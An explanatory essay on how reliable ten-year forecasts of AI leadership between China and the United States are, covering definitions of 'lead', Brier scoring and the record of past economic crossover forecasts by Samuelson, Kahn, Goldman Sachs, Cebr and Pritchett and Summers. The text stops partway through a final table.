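# How reliable are ten-year forecasts of which nation will lead in AI?

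## What a forecast of AI leadership claims and how it can be scored

A forecast of AI leadership is a prediction that one country, usually China or the United States, will be ahead of the rest in artificial intelligence at some later date. Such forecasts appear in arguments over chip exports, research budgets and safety rules, more often as an assumption than as a claim anyone defends. A typical one is "China will lead the world in AI by 2036". It specifies a country, a field and a date, but nobody can score it without a definition of "lead". If in 2036 American companies sell the most capable models, Chinese researchers write the most-cited papers, and a small Gulf state has the largest share of its people using AI, each country will lead by a different measure.

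### Four meanings of "lead"

Most people who speak of an AI race mean a contest to build the best frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and in this sense a country leads when its companies make the strongest one. American companies do so in 2026, though the size of their lead depends on the measure. MeriTalk (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company behind the Claude models, put the lead at several months at least. First place had also changed hands several times since early 2025, so a forecast about the best model should specify how long the lead must last as well as the date. Otherwise, a forecast that China will lead on 31 December 2036 would count as correct even if China fell behind again by February,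 though such a brief lead would mean little. People usually care about a durable lead, one that lasts long enough for a country to turn it into lasting economic or military power. Anthropic objects to the word "race" on similar grounds, because the word suggests a finish line and the company expects the contest to continue without one.

Compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI models, is easier to count. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 10% of the world total by performance but 18% by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. An older Epoch AI count, which assigned large computing clusters to the country where they are located, gave China 15% in May 2025. Some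 of the difference between these figures for China comes from the dates, but a good deal comes from what is counted. A forecaster also has to decide whether a data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian.

China may already lead in AI if "lead" means producing the most influential research. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the same AI Index, ranks China first in AI publications, citations and patent grants. China had 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. But the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 35, and US patents had more impact. United Nations University described this more as two different races than as one.

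Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, produces the oddest ranking. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures it as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from usage data on its own software, corrected for devices and internet access. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, the United States was 21st with 31.3%, and China was not in the top 25. The American share rose to 33.0% the next quarter, but its rank didn't change, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives an earlier Microsoft estimate of 15.4% for China, when the American figure was 26.3%. The Chinese estimate is shaky because Microsoft's data captures little of the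 activity in parts of the country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Opening a chatbot once is also a shallow form of diffusion compared with the kind the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes. He argues that past technological revolutions favoured the great power that spread a technology through its economy, not necessarily the one that pioneered it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat this as one side of an open dispute. If Ding is right, the most important ranking is of how well countries spread AI through their economies, which is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic further divides diffusion into adoption at home and worldwide use of a country's technology.

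So the United States leads on models and compute, China leads on much of research, and neither leads on Microsoft's measure of use. The choice among these meanings of leadership can favor one country. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual American focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". The two governments also have different goals, so each could reach its own and declare that it had won. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use as a tool and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.

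### Point forecasts, scenarios, targets and probabilities

Even with "lead" pinned down, people make several sorts of statement about the future and readers tend to treat them all as predictions.

A point forecast gives one value or one date. Anthropic's paper repeats an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total compute as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anyone with the sales figures can later measure how far off the estimate was. But it includes no measure of confidence, and a miss means something different if the forecaster was nearly certain than if they were guessing.

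A forecast also needs a probability, such as "there is a 30% chance that Huawei matches Nvidia by 2030". Forecasters often leave this out. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, called it "unlikely" that Huawei would catch up by 2030. The date and the rival are clear, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%.

Scenarios describe what could happen under stated conditions. Anthropic set out two for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its limits on chip sales and democracies hold a commanding lead. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic gave neither scenario a probability, so what happens in 2028 cannot be used to judge whether the company was over- or underconfident. Scenarios are also useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan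 without first agreeing on how likely it is.

A government target states an intention, so missing it is not a forecasting error. China's aim of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 is evidence of where money and effort will go, but a writer who cites it as the expected outcome is making their own forecast.

### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

The standard tool for scoring probabilities is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, uses it in this form. (Some researchers add up the squared differences for both answers, which doubles every figure.) Over N forecasts, with p for each probability and o for each outcome:

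Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives China a 90% chance of leading on some agreed measure by a certain date scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if China does not lead and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, which makes it a useful baseline. A forecaster who always says 90% and is right a fraction q of the time averages 0.81 − 0.80q. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster beats the baseline only when q is above 0.70. Overstating confidence doesn't help, because a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by reporting p.

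A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, but a forecast of which nation will lead in AI in 2036 resolves only once. One failed 90% forecast proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see one in ten such forecasts fail. The evidence on whether to trust the forecaster has to come from their forecasts on other questions.

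A forecaster can also be well calibrated without having any special insight. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gives the example in a review of long-range forecasting of a person who predicts with 50% confidence that a fair coin will land heads. Forecasts should therefore be compared with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose challengers had overtaken leaders within ten years in two of ten similar rivalries. A forecaster who knew nothing else should start at 20%. If that rate held, saying 20% every time would score 0.16 on average, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Anyone who says 80% should explain why this case is different. The difficulty is deciding which past cases are comparable, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

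Scoring a forecast requires a question that someone can settle when the forecast date arrives. Open Philanthropy compares two old predictions. The 1972 prediction "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" was wrong, since the level was about 370 ppm. The 1964 prediction "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" cannot be scored, because its makers did not say how reliable the forecasts had to be.

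A test used to score a ten-year forecast may stop being useful before the ten years are up. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was hard in 2020, when the model GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and Sarma and colleagues describe later models as scoring so close together that the test barely distinguishes them. A 2020 forecast of which country would top MMLU in 2030 would now have little bearing on which country leads in AI. A forecast for 2036 could address this problem by naming judges in advance. Open Philanthropy cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a disputed energy technology, which two named people were to settle, with three physicists in reserve.

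### Why older forecasts have to stand in

No ten-year forecast about today's frontier models has come due. ChatGPT, which made such models widely known, appeared in November 2022, and a ten-year forecast made that month comes due in late 2032. Shorter forecasts have been scored, but the record is limited. According to Martin, thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded tournament, put probabilities on world events between 1 and 549 days ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, fuzzy ones.

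That leaves earlier forecasts of economic growth, national power and technology, whose outcomes are now known. Like forecasts of AI leadership, they concern rivalry between states that lasts for years, and national prestige gives people reasons to prefer one answer. In both cases, governments also react to what they expect. The forecast by Somala and Bye depends heavily on American export controls, which a future president could lift. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about chips and became the timetable that the industry worked to. Between rivals, a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. A warning that China is about to overtake the United States may prompt measures that stop it, in which case the forecast fails partly because people believed it.

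But AI changes much faster than a national economy. World AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. An economy that grows 5% a year takes about fourteen years to double, so a ten-year forecast of its output covers less than one doubling. At the present rate, AI computing capacity would double seventeen times in ten years, growing more than 100,000-fold. That can hardly continue, so the trend will probably break within the forecast period, and the forecaster has to guess when.

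AI also depends on very few firms. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. One bad product decision or one blockade could therefore change a country's position in AI, whereas the luck of millions of businesses averages out in a national economy.

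AI may also accelerate its own development. Anthropic argues that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so an advantage in compute compounds into better methods and then a durable lead. If so, the leader might pull away in a way that past rivalries in growth or technology can't help us predict. Sarma and colleagues present the opposing view that hardware, data or the supply of new ideas will slow this process, in which case past rivalries remain a fair guide.

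Speed and concentration are both reasons to expect AI forecasters to do worse than earlier forecasters did. Self-acceleration could make a lead more predictable once it began, but someone forecasting in 2026 would still have to know when it would begin and who would be ahead at the time. The record of earlier forecasts is best used as a starting point, and it probably overstates how accurate AI forecasts will be.

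### The selection problem

Judging old forecasts is risky because people remember the spectacular failures. People still quote predictions from the 1980s that Japan would overtake the United States, but predictions from the same years that it would not are harder to recall because they don't make a good story. Open Philanthropy found that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while writers who doubt it list a few disasters. Neither list gives a failure rate, since twenty famous failures could come from twenty-five forecasts or two thousand.

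Case histories are useful because they show how a forecast went wrong, including which trend was extended and what broke it, but they cannot show how often that happens. Statistical studies of growth can measure how often trends break, because they include every country with usable data and researchers can't pick the cases. However, they test whether trends persist, not the judgement of a person who might have foreseen the break. Collections of scored forecasts test that judgement directly, but when Open Philanthropy looked for studies that had scored large numbers of long-range predictions, it found only a few, all weakened by faults such as vague wording, missing probabilities or the lack of a baseline. The closest to a proper test was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about events up to 25 years away.

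## Predictions that one economy would overtake another

A crossover forecast gives the year in which one country will overtake another on some measure, most often total output. Economists have made such forecasts about the United States for more than sixty years, with first the Soviet Union, then Japan, then China as the challenger. These forecasts are easier to score than most long-range predictions because they specify a year and statisticians keep measuring output. For China, there are also two long series of forecasts, from the bank Goldman Sachs and the London consultancy Cebr, which include minor revisions to the date as well as embarrassing ones.

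### The arithmetic of a crossover date

The date depends on how much larger the leader is today and how much faster the challenger grows. Suppose the leader's output is L and grows at a rate g_L, while the challenger's output is C and grows at g_C. After t years the two outputs are L·e^(g_L·t) and C·e^(g_C·t). They are equal when

t = ln(L / C) ÷ (g_C − g_L)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a growth rate of 2.5% counts as 0.025.

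Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 estimates of output as $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. China's output is therefore 66% of America's. If that share is rounded to 65%, the time China needs to catch up is roughly ln(1/0.65), or 0.43, divided by the gap between the two countries' annual growth rates. China would draw level in about 12 years (2038) if it grew 3.5 percentage points a year faster, 17 years if it grew 2.5 points faster, and 29 years (2055) if it grew 1.5 points faster.

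Overestimating the gap in growth rates shifts the predicted crossover date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If a forecaster expects a gap of 2.5 percentage points, the predicted date will be five years too late if the gap is actually 3.5, but twelve years too early if it is 1.5. If the gap closes first, the crossover never comes. Gaps often close, because very fast growth seldom lasts and challengers tend to slow down as they catch up.

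The date when one country would overtake another in AI compute is even more sensitive to the assumed growth rates, because compute grows so fast. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much as China, and the world total doubles about every seven months. If American compute kept to that pace and China's doubled every six months, China would catch up in about ten years. If China's took two weeks longer to double, a difference too small for anyone to forecast, catching up would take 21 years.

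### Samuelson and the Soviet Union

Paul Samuelson's *Economics* taught generations of American students. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, Samuelson wrote in the 1961 edition that Soviet output was about half of America's but growing faster, and would overtake it between 1984 and 1997. He drew a graph that started both economies in 1960 and extended each at a range of growth rates. The lowest Soviet rate was above the highest American one, as the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) points out, so the projections differed only in when the Soviet Union would overtake the United States.

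With a starting ratio of two, the formula implies that Samuelson assumed a growth gap of 2.9 percentage points a year for the 1984 date and 1.9 for the 1997 date. By the 1980 edition, the dates had moved to 2002 to 2012. The earliest projected crossover was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980. The Soviet economy remained far behind when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found the same problem in other textbooks of the period. Their writers claimed that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, but kept the ratio of Soviet to American output constant for two decades. These claims are inconsistent, because an economy at 50% of its rival's size that grows two percentage points a year faster for twenty years ends up at about 75%. Campbell McConnell's textbook put Soviet output at half of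 America's in 1963, growing two to three times as fast, but the 1990 edition still put it at half. Readers could see this evidence against the growth rates only by comparing old and new editions.

Levy and Peart blame the economists' tools more than their politics. Samuelson and McConnell relied on the production possibilities frontier, a curve showing the most a country can make of one good for each amount of another. Placing a country on the curve assumes that it wastes nothing. Growth then depends only on how the country divides output between consumption and investment, so the Soviet Union, which invested more, should grow faster. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were to the left of Samuelson but avoided the mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sympathy for socialism produced the forecast. They wrote more about how Soviet institutions worked and trusted simple models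 less.

The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecasters using the standard growth model, in which output depends on capital, labour and a country's technological and organisational competence. Bryan Caplan describes and attacks his argument in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong accepts that Soviet competence was lower but sees no strong reason for the proportional gap to change, so heavy investment should have narrowed the gap in output. This is a fair defence of the 1961 edition of Samuelson's textbook, but it is weaker for the 1980 edition because, in the same model, extra investment raises growth only for a time, as each new machine adds less than the last. By 1980 Samuelson also had two more decades of figures. Caplan recalls that the 1989 edition still described the Soviet economy as proof that a command economy could "function and even thrive".

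Official estimates at first lent credibility to the forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry might keep growing at 8 or 9% a year. If it did, the gap between the two countries would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster (Trachtenberg, 2018, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*). John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44% of America's in the first presidential debate of 1960 and warned of the day it would reach 60 or 70%.

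In January 1964, however, the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained part of the drop, and growth recovered somewhat, but the agency stopped describing a rapid catch-up. In 1970 it estimated that Soviet output had risen only from 48% of American output in 1961 to 51% in 1969. In 1984 it estimated that the figure had slipped to 55%, from 58% in 1975. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later accused the agency of making the Soviet economy look three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the estimates were probably too high, but by far less than that, and shows that specialists were openly discussing the slowdown by the mid-1960s. The forecast of a catch-up therefore remained in the textbook for at least sixteen years after the CIA had dropped it.

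The forecast was also wrong about American growth, which rose from an average of 2.8% a year in President Eisenhower's second term to 5.7% in the four years after Kennedy took office, partly because of Kennedy's policies. Kennedy had campaigned on the danger of the United States being overtaken, so that fear may have helped a little to prevent the crossover.

### Japan

The futurist Herman Kahn predicted in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that Japan would pass the United States in income per person by about 1990 and probably match its total output by about 2000. The arithmetic was reasonable, since Japan's output was roughly a fifth of America's and had grown about six percentage points a year faster in the 1960s. If that difference in growth had continued, Japan's output would have matched America's in 1997.

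But Japan's growth slowed, from an average of 10.4% in the 1960s to 5.0% in the 1970s, 4.0% in the 1980s and 1.8% in the 1990s, according to Wilson and Purushothaman's *Dreaming With BRICs* (2003). The prediction that Japan would become the largest economy still regained popularity in the late 1980s, because the yen had roughly doubled against the dollar, which made Japan's output look far bigger in dollars. By 1995 that output was about 70% of America's. The IMF now puts it at $4.34 trillion for 2026, or 13% of America's, according to 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026).

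### Goldman Sachs on China

In a 2003 paper for Goldman Sachs, Wilson and Purushothaman wrote that predictions about the Soviet Union and Japan had been badly off the mark. They tried to do better with their own forecasts for Brazil, Russia, India and China, the "BRICs", up to 2050. They warned that simple extrapolation "gives silly answers", because if China kept growing at 8%, its economy would be 25 times the size of America's by the middle of the century.

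Wilson and Purushothaman modelled growth using the number of workers, the stock of capital and efficiency. They took the number of workers from American census projections and calculated the stock of capital from assumed investment rates. In their model, efficiency rose fastest in the countries furthest behind, which had the most to copy, so growth slowed as a country caught up. China's projected growth fell from 8.0% in the first five years to 2.9% in the last five. They also expected about a third of the BRICs' increase in dollar output to come from stronger currencies, because currencies tend to strengthen as a country's productivity rises.

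The forecasters predicted that China would pass the United States in 2041, or in 2039 according to the next page, and Japan by 2015. China passed Japan in 2010, and Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025) ranks China second and Japan third for that year. The forecasters had been too cautious about Chinese growth, which they expected to be 8.0% in the first half of the decade and 7.2% in the second. It averaged 10.3%.

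Goldman's economists responded by predicting that China would become the world's largest economy sooner. *How Solid are the BRICs?* (O'Neill, Wilson and colleagues, 2005) put the date at 2040, later papers put it at 2027, and the 2011 projections put it around 2025. *The Path to 2075* (Daly and Gedminas, 2022) put it around 2035, about ten years later than the 2011 projections.

In a 2005 paper, O'Neill and colleagues objected to calling their projections forecasts. They wrote that they had only suggested China could have the largest economy by 2041 "if everything went right". They did include such warnings in the original paper, and wrote that there was a good chance the projections would not come true. But they also refer to "our updated forecasts" in the 2005 paper, and neither paper gives a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether 2041 was the middle of the range or its optimistic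 end.

Between 2011 and 2022, Goldman pushed back the date when it expected China's economy to overtake America's by ten years, even though its growth forecasts for the 2010s had been accurate. It had predicted average growth of 7.5% for China and 2.2% for the United States in 2010–19, and the actual rates were 7.7% and 2.3%. Daly and Gedminas moved the date mainly because they cut China's expected growth from 5.4% to 4.2% for the 2020s and from 3.5% to 2.5% for the 2030s. The dollar had also risen sharply, which made the American economy larger relative to China's than Goldman had expected.

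They still had reasons to expect a crossover. China's output had risen from 12% of America's in 2000 to just under 80%, its potential growth was about two points higher, and they thought the dollar was overvalued and likely to fall. Four years later, the ratio is 66%. If the two economies grow from here at the rates Daly and Gedminas projected, China will grow faster than the United States by 2.1 points a year until 2029, 0.8 in the 2030s and 0.1 in the 2040s, and the United States will grow faster after that. China's output would peak at about 77% of America's around 2050, unless Chinese prices or the yuan rose. The lower starting point is therefore enough to eliminate the crossover expected in nine years, even with the same growth projections.

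### Cebr's thirteen dates

The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr) publishes its World Economic League Table every December. Its economists estimate each country's current output in dollars and forecast real growth, inflation and the exchange rate for the next fifteen years. The table below gives the year they expected China to overtake the United States in dollar terms.

| Published in December | Expected crossover | Years ahead |
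|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2028 | 15 |
| 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
| 2015 | 2029 | 14 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2017 | 2030 | 13 |
| 2018 | 2032 | 14 |
| 2019 | 2033 | 14 |
| 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| 2021 | 2030 | 9 |
| 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| 2023 | 2037 | 14 |
| 2024 | after 2039 | more than 15 |
| 2025 | 2045 | 20 |

Only one of these dates has arrived. In 2025, the year Cebr named in December 2014, China's output was $19.4 trillion, or 63% of America's output of about $30.6 trillion, according to IMF figures in StatisticsTimes (2026). The two forecasts of 2028 have not yet failed, but for them to come true, China's economy would have to grow about 21 percentage points a year faster than America's.

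In its 2013 press release, reprinted in *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028* (McIntyre, 2013), Cebr called its date "much later than most previous predictions". The next year, Cebr brought the date forward by three years, although the Chinese economy had changed little. It explained that China had revised its statistics, adding an amount as large as Malaysia's economy. Revisions can also undo past crossovers. Cebr admitted in the same release that Brazil's overtaking of Britain in 2011, which it had publicly announced, "did not actually happen".

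In 2015, Cebr pushed back its forecast of when China's economy would overtake America's to 2029, because of slower growth and a weaker yuan. In 2017 it moved the date to 2030 because President Trump's trade policy had hurt the American economy less than it had feared, Inverse reported. The next year it moved the date to 2032 because of looser Chinese monetary policy and a lower exchange rate, according to DispatchLIVE's *Emerging nations will take longer to outpace developed economies* (2018). Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2020* put the date at 2033, and Cebr's deputy chairman, Douglas McWilliams, called American strength the biggest surprise.

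During the pandemic, Cebr moved its date for China overtaking the United States five years earlier. China had contained the virus and was growing again while the United States was not, and Cebr concluded that the crisis had "certainly tipped this rivalry in China's favor", as Fortune (2021) reported. Oxford Economics, another British forecaster, moved its date from 2030 to 2029 for the same reason. The two firms' agreement was weak evidence because both were reacting to the same few months of data.

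The forecast date for China to overtake the United States first slipped a year later, to 2030, according to Reuters' *World economy to top $100 trillion in 2022 for first time* (2021). Cebr (2023) still thought a crossover almost certain eventually. The next edition moved the date to 2037, nine years later than the 2020 edition had forecast, Commersant noted. The December 2024 edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* put the crossover beyond its fifteen-year horizon because of weak demand and trouble in the property sector. The latest edition forecasts it for 2045, mainly because Cebr has become more pessimistic about the United States. The best argument for expecting China to overtake is still that it has more than four times America's population, so it needs only about a quarter of America's income per person to have the larger economy, but this doesn't indicate when that will happen.

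Over twelve years, Cebr has revised its predicted crossover date to 17 years later. It moved the date later eight times and earlier three times. An unbiased forecaster should move it in each direction about equally often. But a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in eleven tosses about one time in nine, so the revisions are only weak evidence that the dates were predictably too early.

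A forecast from December 2012 is easier to test because it gave a figure for a fixed year. Cebr expected China's economy to grow from 53% of America's to 83% by 2022, with the United States, China and Japan still ranked first, second and third, according to Gulf Business' *World Economic League Table 2013* (2012). The ranking was right, so a test of the ranking alone would have counted the forecast as fully correct. But the ratio was about 70%, which means it had risen less than two-thirds as much as Cebr expected.

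### What broke the 2020 forecast

A country's output in dollars rises for three reasons: it produces more, its prices go up, or its currency strengthens. For small changes the effects simply add:

growth in dollar output ≈ real growth + inflation + change in the currency's value

According to the World Economic Forum (2021), Cebr's 2020 edition forecast real growth of 5.7% a year in China until 2025 and 4.5% after that. For the United States, it forecast 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 1.6% after that. The gap would be roughly four percentage points at first, narrowing to about three. But China's output was about 70% of America's in 2020, so it needed to gain about 4.5 points every year to draw level by 2028. Cebr must have been counting on Chinese inflation or a stronger yuan to make up the difference.

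From 2021 to 2025 China's real growth averaged a little over 5% a year on the official figures, so Cebr had that nearly right. The United States grew a little over 3% a year, helped by a strong rebound in 2021, which left China about two points ahead. But prices rose about 4% a year across the American economy and only about 1% in China, which more than offset China's lead in real growth. The yuan also lost nearly 1% a year against the dollar. Together, these differences reduced China's GDP in dollars from 70% of America's to 63%, a relative decline of about 2% a year.

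Real growth accounts for about two percentage points of the annual shortfall from what Cebr's forecast required, and prices and the currency together account for more than four.

Long-range forecasters usually assume, as Wilson and Purushothaman did in 2003, that if one country's prices rise faster, its currency will lose value to match, leaving the comparison in dollars unchanged. After 2020 the United States had higher inflation than China, but the dollar rose against the yuan. This may reverse, as Daly and Gedminas expected, and China's GDP has recovered from 63% to 66% of US GDP in the past year, although part of the change could come from revisions between two sets of IMF figures. At that rate China would draw level in about ten years, but at its average rate over the past five years it never would.

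Exchange rates can spoil even a one-year forecast. In December 2024 Cebr expected India's economy to pass Japan's in 2025, but a year later it moved the date to 2026. The IMF's October figures put India at $4.06 trillion this year, behind Japan's $4.34 trillion. Real growth cannot explain the delay, because India's economy is growing several times as fast as Japan's, which the IMF expects to grow by 0.7% both this year and next. The IMF now expects both India and Britain to pass Japan in 2027. But the three countries' projected outputs are within about 1% of each other, so an ordinary month's change in exchange rates could alter the order.

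### Why China had already passed the United States

The comparisons above use market exchange rates, the prices at which people trade currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) instead adjusts for what money buys in each country. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $6 in Chengdu, the Chengdu haircut adds only a fifth as much to output at market rates. PPP counts both at the same price because they are much the same service. Services like this are cheap in poorer countries because wages are low and the services can't be imported.

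The adjustment is very large for China. A year ago, the IMF projected that the US economy would be $11.2 trillion larger than China's in 2026 at market rates. At PPP, StatisticsTimes (2026) puts China ahead by $11.7 trillion, which makes its economy more than a third larger than America's. The two comparisons imply that prices in China average about half the American level. With a growth gap of 2.5 percentage points, doubling the challenger's size in the crossover formula brings the crossover date forward by 28 years.

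Measured by purchasing power parity (PPP), China had already overtaken the United States while economists were still arguing about when it would. Cebr dates the crossover to 2013. This date is uncertain, because statisticians estimate PPP from occasional surveys of prices around the world, and a World Bank comparison put the two economies almost exactly level in 2017.

Forecasters and journalists often fail to say which measure they are using. China Daily's *Chinese economy to overtake US later than thought* (December 2013) set Cebr's date of 2028 beside a prediction of 2016 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD had adjusted for differences in prices between countries and Cebr had not, so the twelve-year gap does not show that they disagreed about China's prospects. By the World Bank's later estimate, the OECD was about right.

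Whether PPP or the market exchange rate is the better measure depends on what a country wants to buy. China pays local prices for engineers, electricity and construction, so PPP better indicates how much of them it can afford. It pays for imported chips in dollars, so the market rate is more useful for those.

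## How well past growth predicts future growth

Samuelson and Kahn both assumed that a fast-growing challenger would keep up its pace for decades. The best-known test of that assumption is *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), in which the Harvard economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. "Asiaphoria" was their word for the belief that China and India would keep growing fast enough to reshape the world economy.

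### One decade against the next

Pritchett and Summers took real output per head from the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. It gave them 66 countries for the 1950s and 142 from the 1970s onwards. They calculated each country's trend growth rate for each decade, then fitted a line across countries:

growth in the next decade = a + b × growth in the last decade + error

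The coefficient b measures persistence. Simple extrapolation assumes that b is 1 and a is 0, so it predicts that a country that grew 8% a year will do so again. If b is 0, past growth does not help predict future growth, and the best guess for every country is the average.

| Decades compared | Correlation | Coefficient b | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 0.38 | 13% |
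| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 0.38 | 12% |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 0.21 | 6% |

With b at 0.3, a country that beat the average by five percentage points in one decade should beat it by only 1.5 points in the next. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even that forecast is weak, because past growth explains at most 13% of the differences between countries a decade later. Over longer gaps it explains almost nothing. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and the 2000s was −0.02.

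These results are hard to reconcile with explanations of fast growth based on a country's culture, geography or institutions. These change slowly, so if they determined growth rates, growth rates would change slowly too. Pritchett and Summers suggest that they affect how rich a country becomes more than how fast it grows over any long period. They also recall that in the late 1980s many people credited Japan's growth to its industrial policy and networks of linked companies, but a decade later the conventional wisdom was nearly the opposite.

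Extrapolation works for countries that grow at about the average rate. Someone who extended Denmark's growth from around the First World War would have predicted its income per head in 2010 to within 1%. Denmark had been growing at 1.9% a year, close to the long-run world average of 2%, so regression to the mean had little effect on its growth. The method fails for fast-growing countries, which are the ones forecast to overtake others.

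Pritchett and Summers found that growth was, if anything, less persistent in large economies, although they left China and India out of this test. This weakens the argument that China might be an exception because it is so large that luck should average out across its many provinces and industries. They also found that fast growth persisted more than slow growth. The coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than the mean, which is less than half of what extrapolation assumes, and 0.07 for those growing more slowly.

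### How booms end

Pritchett and Summers found that fast growth often stops abruptly rather than fading gradually. They used a statistical procedure to divide each country's history into episodes of at least eight years, each with its own growth rate. Output per head grew by more than 6% a year in 28 episodes, which had a median length of nine years. Seven of these were still running when the data ended, and 19 of the other 21 gave way to slower growth. At the median, growth fell by 4.65 percentage points to 2.1%, about the world average.

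Fast growth can give way to long stagnation. Brazil's output per head grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then not at all for 22 years, which nobody was predicting in 1980. Taiwan's slowdown was much milder, from 6.8% a year over 32 years to 3.5%.

Some of the fall in growth is built in, because the procedure finds the episodes after the fact. If growth changes after a spell above 6%, it will usually change downwards, so the size of the fall is better evidence than its direction. China is also hard to judge by the typical case, because by 2010 it had kept up its pace for 33 years, longer than any other country in the data.

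Pritchett and Summers thought a sudden stop in growth especially plausible in China. Investors there relied more on relationships with particular officials than on courts, so a change in who held power could unsettle many investments at once. Growth slowed after 21 of the 22 rapid moves towards democracy they examined, by a median of three percentage points. All 22 followed above-average growth, so regression to the mean would have slowed most of those countries anyway, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks.

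### Scoring the China forecast

China's output was $8.9 trillion in 2013, and its output per head had grown 9.74% a year in the 2000s. Pritchett and Summers calculated that output would reach $60 trillion in 2033 if that rate continued. For their own prediction, they added each country's income to the equation, since poorer countries have more to copy. With China's figures, the equation gave growth per head of 5.01% a year until 2023 and 3.28% a year for the decade after, which would bring output to $21 trillion in 2033. The two results differ by $39 trillion entirely because they assume fast growth lasts for different lengths of time.

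Few forecasters at the time expected 9.74% growth to continue, but most expected more than 5%. The OECD forecast that China's output per head would grow 6.6% a year from 2011 to 2030. In 2010 the economic historian Robert Fogel made a much higher forecast, that China's total output would reach $123 trillion by 2040. To reach that from the IMF's estimate for 2026, China would have to grow 13% a year in dollars for fourteen years. It would still need more than 7% a year at purchasing power parity, which makes its economy look about twice as large.

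The first of the two decades is now over. The table compares the scenarios with the outcome.

| Scenario | Growth per head, 2013–23 | Rise in total output | Output in 2023, in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 9.74% | 164% | $23.6 trillion |
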